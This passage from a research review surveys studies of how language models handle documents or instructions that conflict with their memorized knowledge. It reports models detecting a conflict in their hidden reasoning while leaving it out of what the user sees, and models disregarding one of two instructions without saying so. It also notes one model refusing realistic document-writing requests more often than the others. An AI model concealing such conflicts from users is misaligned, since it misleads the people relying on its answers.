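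Most models kept following the instruction longer when the answers were full sentences. To find out why, the researchers tried one task with one-word answers that depended on the question, and another with varied sentences unrelated to the question. GPT-5.2 and Gemma-3 27B followed the instruction much more often with the varied sentences, which suggests that varying the answers helps and making them depend on the question doesn't. This would make sense if induction heads drive the effect, because they have an exact phrase to copy with the one-word answers but not with the varied sentences. Llama 3.3 did the opposite, following the instruction 99 percent of the time with a fixed word and 51 or 73 percent with varied sentences, depending on the topic.

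Written reasoning helped both of the models tested with it. On fixed phrases, Hermes-4 70B went from 2 to 68 percent and GPT-5.2 from 17 to 64 percent. But it didn't always work. In one case, Hermes wrote in its reasoning that it should answer "USA", then answered "EU". In another, it concluded that the user must have wanted French all along because the earlier replies were in French.

A person who joined a conversation in which the user had accepted dozens of French answers might also draw that second conclusion. Camassa and Shiller tested this by explaining in the instruction that they had written the earlier replies and that the model should still follow the instruction once those replies ended. Five of six models then followed it more often, with Gemma-3 12B improving from 14 to 54 percent. Llama 3.3 fell from 100 to 52 percent. Camassa and Shiller attributed the drop to noise in a small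 sample, but with 15 trials at each conversation length, a drop that large is unlikely to be chance.

### Competition within the prompt

In these experiments, a model that ignores the instruction may still be following the prompt. Both "EU" and "USA" are answers based on the prompt, and nothing learned in training favours either as a reply to a question about chemistry. Treating the prompt as a single source that can conflict only with memory would therefore miss the conflict between parts of the prompt.

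Training can still influence which part of the prompt a model follows. Some of the fixed phrases were "The earth is round" and "The earth is flat", with one as the instruction and the other as the pattern. On average, models followed the true instruction 33 percent of the time and the false one 23 percent. They followed the instruction to say "I love being helpful" 32 percent of the time and "I hate being helpful" 18 percent. Over both kinds of phrase, Claude Opus 4.6 followed the instruction 87 percent of the time when it agreed with training and 6 percent when it didn't, while Llama 3.3 and Gemma-3 27B showed almost no difference. When Opus fails to follow the false instruction, the cause could therefore be the pattern, training or both.

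Two explicit instructions can also conflict, and their positions then affect which one a model follows. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open models conflicting instructions. When both instructions were in the same message, the models followed the first between 72 and 95 percent of the time. When they were in separate messages, the models followed the first only 23 to 63 percent of the time. The models mentioned the conflict in at most 3 percent of the replies that followed one of the two instructions, so a user would rarely learn from the answer that the model had disregarded the other.

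## Documents that contradict what current assistants know

People often ask an assistant questions about a document they provide, and many assistants also search for documents themselves. Two well-known studies seemed to disagree about what models do when a document contradicts the memorized answer. According to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, the May 2026 study of five assistants, models in the older of those two studies kept the memorized answer about 47 percent of the time, while models in the newer one followed the document about 96 percent of the time.

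### Swapped names and freshly written passages

The older study is Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. They took passages that answered a question and replaced every mention of the answer with another name. In one passage, the United States enters the First World War by declaring war on Taiwan instead of Germany. When they asked whom the United States fought, the model still answered "Germany". They measured how often this happened with the memorization ratio:

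memorization ratio = memorized answers / (memorized answers + in-context answers)

Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned a model called T5 to answer questions from passages, then measured how often it gave the answer it had learned in training when a passage contradicted that answer. They excluded answers that matched neither source. The results vary too much for one average to represent them. The model gave the learned answer 29.5 percent of the time on questions from its own training set, but only 1.5 percent of the time on new questions whose answers did not occur in that set. On questions from the training set, the share rose from below 15 percent in the smallest T5 model (60 million parameters) to at least 50 percent in the largest (11 billion).

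The 1.5 percent may be so low because the model had not learned the answers in training. Longpre and colleagues used only questions that the model answered correctly when given the original passage, so it could have taken those answers from the passage.

Fine-tuning also affected how much T5 relied on a passage. The training passages came from a search system, and some did not contain the answer. The model relied on memory more when the researchers trained it on worse search results, and less when every training passage contained the answer. Adding passages with swapped names to the training set cut the ratio on training questions from 29.5 to 2.6 percent and raised accuracy on new, unaltered questions from 32.9 to 40.0 percent.

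The newer study, *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), is by a different group from the one that proposed the Bayesian account. The researchers had ChatGPT write new passages supporting different answers instead of editing existing ones. One passage describes Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France, with a royal palace.

The same models received both kinds of passage, with instructions to answer from the passage. When the passages had swapped names, the models often kept the memorized answer. When the passages were freshly written, the memorization ratio on PopQA, a large set of factual questions, was 3.7 percent for ChatGPT, 8.9 percent for GPT-4 and 15.8 percent for PaLM 2. The 96 percent figure therefore matches ChatGPT's result, not an average over models.

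A passage with a swapped name often still contains clues to the true answer. One such passage calls London the capital of the USA and then mentions the Washington Monument, so a careful reader would suspect a mistake. Xie and colleagues' results are good evidence that coherence matters, because they compared the two kinds of passage on the same models. Coherence may not explain the whole gap between the two studies, which also used different models and answer formats.

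Models abandoned a memorized answer much less often when another passage supported it. With one passage on each side, GPT-4's memorization ratio rose from 8.9 to 65.4 percent. Even with two passages against the memorized answer and one for it, the ratio was 50.3 percent. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias. But the supporting passage was the model's own earlier explanation of its answer, so the result may also reflect a bias toward the model's own text.

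GPT-4 had answered nearly half of the PopQA questions incorrectly from memory, and Xie and colleagues kept those questions in the test. For some of them, the contrary passage gave the right answer, so following it wasn't always a mistake.

### One false sentence, before and after the model has answered

*Three Regimes* used 450 PopQA questions, mostly about who directed or wrote something. For each question, it used a one-sentence document that stated a random false answer of the right type. The first column of the table shows how many questions each assistant answered correctly with no document, and the other columns show how often, in percent, it gave the false answer. For the last three columns, the assistant answered the question on its own before seeing the document. Well-known subjects are the third with the most Wikipedia page views, and little-known subjects are the third with the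 fewest.

| Model | Correct with no document | False sentence only | After own answer, all | Little-known | Well-known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 95.3 | 71.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 94.6 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2 | 97.6 | 96.0 | 96.0 | 94.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.1 | 84.7 | 72.5 | 84.6 | 53.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 64.4 | 43.4 |

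The assistants did not know many of the answers, so following the false sentence was often not an override. But the rates in the second column are so high that the assistants must also have followed it on most of the answers they did know. Claude knew 234 of the 450 answers and failed to follow only 4 of the 450 sentences, so it must have followed the false sentence on at least 230 of the answers it knew, or 98 percent. The same calculation gives at least 97 percent for GPT-5.5.

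Four of the assistants followed the sentence less often after giving their own answer, while Gemini hardly changed. When the model's answer appeared only as a reminder in the user's message ("You said …"), the drop was much smaller for Claude and almost absent for GPT-5.5. The paper concludes that assistants treat such a reminder as just more text from the user, and that the answer really competes with the sentence only when it appears as the model's own earlier reply.

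That's plausible, but in the two-turn version the user also introduces the false sentence by saying that a new source disagrees, a warning the reminder version lacks. That warning alone could make a model check the claim against what it knows. A two-turn conversation without the warning would show how much of the drop comes from the earlier reply.

After the assistants had answered, they followed the false sentence less often when the subject was better known. Each time the subject's page views rose by a factor of about 2.7, the odds of following the false sentence fell by 31 to 40 percent. The trend for Gemini was not robust. Part of this trend probably reflects whether the model knows the answer at all, because assistants know more answers about famous subjects. The paper separates correct from incorrect first answers only in the reminder version. In that version, Llama followed the false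 sentence 83.0 percent of the time when its own answer had been wrong and 56.6 percent when it had been right. For GPT-5.5, the two rates were 98.3 and 98.2 percent.

These results come from a single author and need replication. The "documents" are single sentences, and some of the random false answers are absurd. For example, one sentence names John Farrow as the director of *Breaking Bad*, a series that began decades after his death.

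The scoring is a bigger concern. A program searched each reply for the answers and ignored words shorter than six characters, so it would miss the surname "Nolan". The paper also gives no rule for a reply that contains both the true name and the document's false one. The program may have counted a reply such as "The text says John Farrow, but the show's creator was Vince Gilligan" as following the document, because it contains the false name.

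### Telling the model which source to use

In another test, *Three Regimes* gave the same five assistants 100 questions under two instructions. One told them to use only the document. The other told them to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors.

Under the first instruction, every assistant gave the document's answer at least 91 percent of the time, and none ever gave the memorized one. Under the second, the published rates of following the document range from 6 to 71 percent. Those rates exclude the many replies that matched neither answer. The table gives the number of replies of each kind out of 100, calculated from the published rates.

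| Model | Document's answer | Memorized answer | Neither | Published rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 77 | 18 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5 | 61 | 34 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 45 | 49 | 12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 41 | 40 | 19 | 51 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 63 | 26 | 11 | 71 |

One instruction nearly eliminated the document's influence on GPT-5.5 and Claude, which then usually gave the memorized answer. Gemini also stopped following the document, but half of its replies matched neither the document nor the memorized answer. Some of those may be refusals to guess, and others may be answers the program failed to recognise.

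DeepSeek followed the document in most cases despite the instruction. This may be partly reasonable, because DeepSeek had learned the fewest answers, and a document with possible errors is still better than no information. But that doesn't fully explain the result, since DeepSeek also followed the document on 39 percent of the questions about well-known subjects.

*Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models* (Zhou et al., 2023) tested two ways to make models follow a passage that contradicts what they learned in training. The first presents the passage as a statement by a person named Bob and asks for the answer in Bob's opinion. The second adds demonstrations in which the passage is false and the answer agrees with it. Both methods made models follow the passage more often.

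The first method works partly by changing the question. If Bob says that London is the capital of Poland, then "London" is the correct answer to a question about Bob's opinion, and it doesn't conflict with anything the model learned about Poland. A higher score with this wording shows that the model can report what a text claims, not that the text has become more convincing.

### Tasks that call for the document, for memory or for both

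*Task Matters* (ACL Findings, 2026) varies what the model should do with a conflicting passage. The five tasks are to copy the relevant sentence from the passage, answer only from the passage, answer only from memory, combine memory with the passage, and answer from two passages that disagree. In every task except copying, the model explains its reasoning and then chooses among four options.

The passages also vary in plausibility. In the paper's running example, the model's answer from training is that flying boulders made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. A plausible passage might attribute the grooves to the planet's gravity, while an implausible one attributes them to an alien dance party. The researchers first asked each model about every fact in several wordings and kept only the facts on which it consistently accepted one answer and rejected the other.

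When instructed to ignore a passage and answer from memory, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2 percent if the passage agreed with its memorized answer. Its score fell to 71.8 percent with an implausible contrary passage and to 33.7 percent with a plausible one.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the five open models. "Reasons" means the plausible contrary passage also included arguments for its answer.

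| Model | Source to use | Passage agrees | Plausible conflict | Plausible, with reasons | Implausible conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | passage | 65.3 | 28.5 | 42.2 | 38.2 |
| Mistral-7B | memory | 62.6 | 18.4 | 6.4 | 51.4 |
| OLMo2-7B | passage | 56.8 | 48.9 | 47.2 | 55.1 |
| OLMo2-7B | memory | 55.7 | 11.9 | 7.4 | 31.2 |
| OLMo2-13B | passage | 25.9 | 16.0 | 20.2 | 4.8 |
| OLMo2-13B | memory | 57.5 | 31.6 | 18.0 | 50.4 |
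| Qwen2.5-7B | passage | 78.8 | 47.2 | 57.4 | 42.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | memory | 82.8 | 48.5 | 28.1 | 62.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | passage | 87.4 | 70.2 | 85.5 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | memory | 76.7 | 25.7 | 4.1 | 48.4 |

Including reasons in the passage raised the scores of four of five models when they had to answer from the passage, and lowered the scores of all five when they had to answer from memory. In both cases, the reasons probably made the models more likely to give the passage's answer, which was counted as right in the first task and wrong in the second.

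Length alone might cause this effect, so the researchers also repeated the original passage until it was as long as the version with reasons. On tasks that required the passage, repetition helped at least as much as adding reasons did. For the memory task, the paper's abstract describes both repetition and reasons as harmful, but its results section reports that repetition did not distract the models much.

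Repetition clearly changed the kind of errors models made when they had to give both answers. In the task that combines memory with a passage, the share of errors in which the model gave only the contrary answer rose from 32 to 46 percent. With two disagreeing passages, it rose from 23 to 48 percent.

Models also had trouble ignoring what they remembered. When GPT-5.2 had to answer only from the passage, its score was about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with ones that agreed with its memory. Poor reading probably wasn't the cause, because the models could copy the relevant sentence from a contrary passage about as well as from one that agreed. By contrast, an instruction to use only the document worked almost perfectly in *Three Regimes*, but there the document was a single sentence that stated the answer outright, so the model had little to do except repeat it.

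Stronger instructions did not reliably help. Telling OLMo2-7B that it "must strictly and exclusively" use one source lowered its average score from 44.5 to 30.8 percent, while Mistral-7B's score rose by three points.

For its plausible conflicts, *Task Matters* uses questions from collections in which two sources support different answers, such as whether most people in an Indian village work in fishing or in a range of professions. The memory task instructs the model to ignore the passage and counts its original answer as correct. A model that changes its answer after reading decent evidence has failed to follow the instruction, but its new answer isn't necessarily false.

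The same kind of conflict can affect models used as graders. *Task Matters* had GPT-4o mark 50 answers against an answer key. GPT-4o agreed with human markers less than they agreed with each other (0.79 against 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). In one case, the correct answer in the key was that people can treat toothache at home. GPT-4o rejected an answer that matched the key because the answer also repeated the passage's advice to put motor oil on the tooth.

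### Facts that change over time

Augenstein reports that altered passages shifted models' answers more when the fact was stable than when it was one that changes, such as who leads a country, although one might expect the opposite. The result comes from DynamicQA, a 2024 dataset by her group that contains stable, changing and disputed facts. A fact's changeability predicted the shift better than its subject's popularity did, but *Three Regimes* quotes weak correlations for both, −0.27 for changeability and −0.10 for popularity.

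This would be a problem in practice, since models most need newer documents for facts that change. But the result may depend on the researchers' measure of persuasion, which is how far a passage shifts the model's whole range of likely answers. If the training text names four prime ministers, the model may already spread its probability over all four, so a passage in favour of one of them can't shift it as far as a passage that contradicts a stable fact could. Counting how often each kind of passage changed the top answer would help to show whether the measure explains the result.

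*Three Regimes* looked for the same effect and found none. It measured change by the number of edits to the subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts. Once the analysis took popularity into account, the number of edits did not predict whether an assistant would follow the false sentence. This is a weak test, because the director of a finished film doesn't change however often people edit the film's entry.

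Augenstein also cautions against applying results from artificial conflicts to real searches. Her group compared artificial datasets with documents that people might retrieve to check a claim. Direct conflicts with a model's knowledge were rare in the real documents, and models rejected these documents less often than the artificial tests would suggest.

### Whether the assistant mentions the conflict

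All of these studies recorded which answer the model gave. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) also recorded whether the model told the user about the conflict. It tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro on questions about health, psychology and economics. It kept only questions that every model answered correctly at least 80 percent of the time with no document, a control that *Three Regimes* lacks.

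For each question, a language model wrote a confident article supporting a wrong answer. One question is about a man with a stab wound to the chest. The correct treatment is to drain blood from around the heart, but the article recommends draining the space around the lungs and includes references.

The models first read an article, then answered multiple-choice questions and gave a short justification. The prompt included no instruction about which source to trust. They chose the article's wrong answer most of the time, and only about a third of the justifications mentioned a conflict. The psychology articles misled the models most often, and the models questioned them least. On FaithEval, an older test whose false claims are more obvious, the models usually kept the right answer.

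Models that mentioned the conflict usually kept the memorized answer. Luo and colleagues call the most common failure silent adoption, in which the model follows the article without comment. In flagged adoption, the model points out the problem but follows the article anyway. Gemini and Qwen did this more than the other models.

Luo and colleagues' results suggest that silent adoption is only partly a failure to register the conflict, which is how they describe it. The conflict appeared in the written reasoning of Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek considerably more often than in the justification that a user would see, so these models sometimes detected the conflict but left it out of the justification. Claude mentioned conflicts more often in its justification than in its reasoning, so the reasoning isn't a complete record either.

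The researchers then embedded the articles in realistic requests, such as requests for help with personal study notes on chest injuries or an emergency department's official protocol. Claude Sonnet 5 refused these requests more often than the other models, especially when the result would be an official document. GPT-5.4 usually did the work but was the most likely to correct the false claim. The other three models were about as willing to write the protocol as the notes.

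Plausibility had a large effect here too. The five models rated each article on a scale from impossible to already established. Nearly all responses to the least plausible articles mentioned a conflict, compared with about a quarter of responses to the most plausible ones. This is partly circular, because a model that misses an error will naturally rate the article as plausible. But every model had answered the underlying question correctly, so a model can evidently give the right answer on a test and still miss the contradiction in a well-written article.

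Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged the responses, and model judges can be biased. As a check, Luo and colleagues also ran the test with accurate articles. The models sometimes objected to those too, but much less often.

### What it means to follow a false document

If an assistant reads that London is the capital of Poland and then gives "London" as the capital, the answer alone doesn't show why. The assistant may be accepting the ‌statement as a supposition, as a student does in a comprehension exercise. It may give the document more weight than its training, which would be sensible if Poland had just moved its capital. Or the document may have kept it from retrieving the correct capital.

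The instruction test in *Three Regimes* is good evidence against the last explanation, at least for GPT-5.5. When the prompt included the same kind of false sentence but asked for the memorized answer, GPT-5.5 gave that answer to 77 of 100 questions. The fact was still available in those cases, as it was in the open models that recovered memorized capitals after researchers rescaled a few attention heads.

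Other results are more compatible with a failure of retrieval. Xie and colleagues tested ChatGPT on questions it had earlier answered consistently from memory. When they gave it a passage unrelated to the question, it chose its memorized answer only 9.8 percent of the time and "uncertain" 72 percent of the time. The passage may have interfered with recall, but ChatGPT may also have been following an instruction to answer from the text.

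Supposition is harder to distinguish from trust. The instruction to use one's own knowledge came with a warning about errors, so it both changed the task and made the document less credible. A model would return to the memorized answer whether it had only supposed the document was true or had trusted it until the warning. Giving the instruction without the warning would separate the two changes.

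The requests in Luo and colleagues' study give better evidence, because someone updating a hospital protocol is not asking the assistant to suppose anything. A model that copies the wrong treatment into the protocol has either accepted the claim or noticed the error without reporting it. Some models rated false articles as fully plausible when asked directly, which looks like acceptance. Some identified the conflict while reasoning but did not tell the user.

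A follow-up question that depends on the fact without drawing attention to it could distinguish the two with less effort. After the assistant has answered "London", the user could ask which city to fly to for a meeting at the Polish parliament. An assistant that had only gone along with the document should answer "Warsaw".
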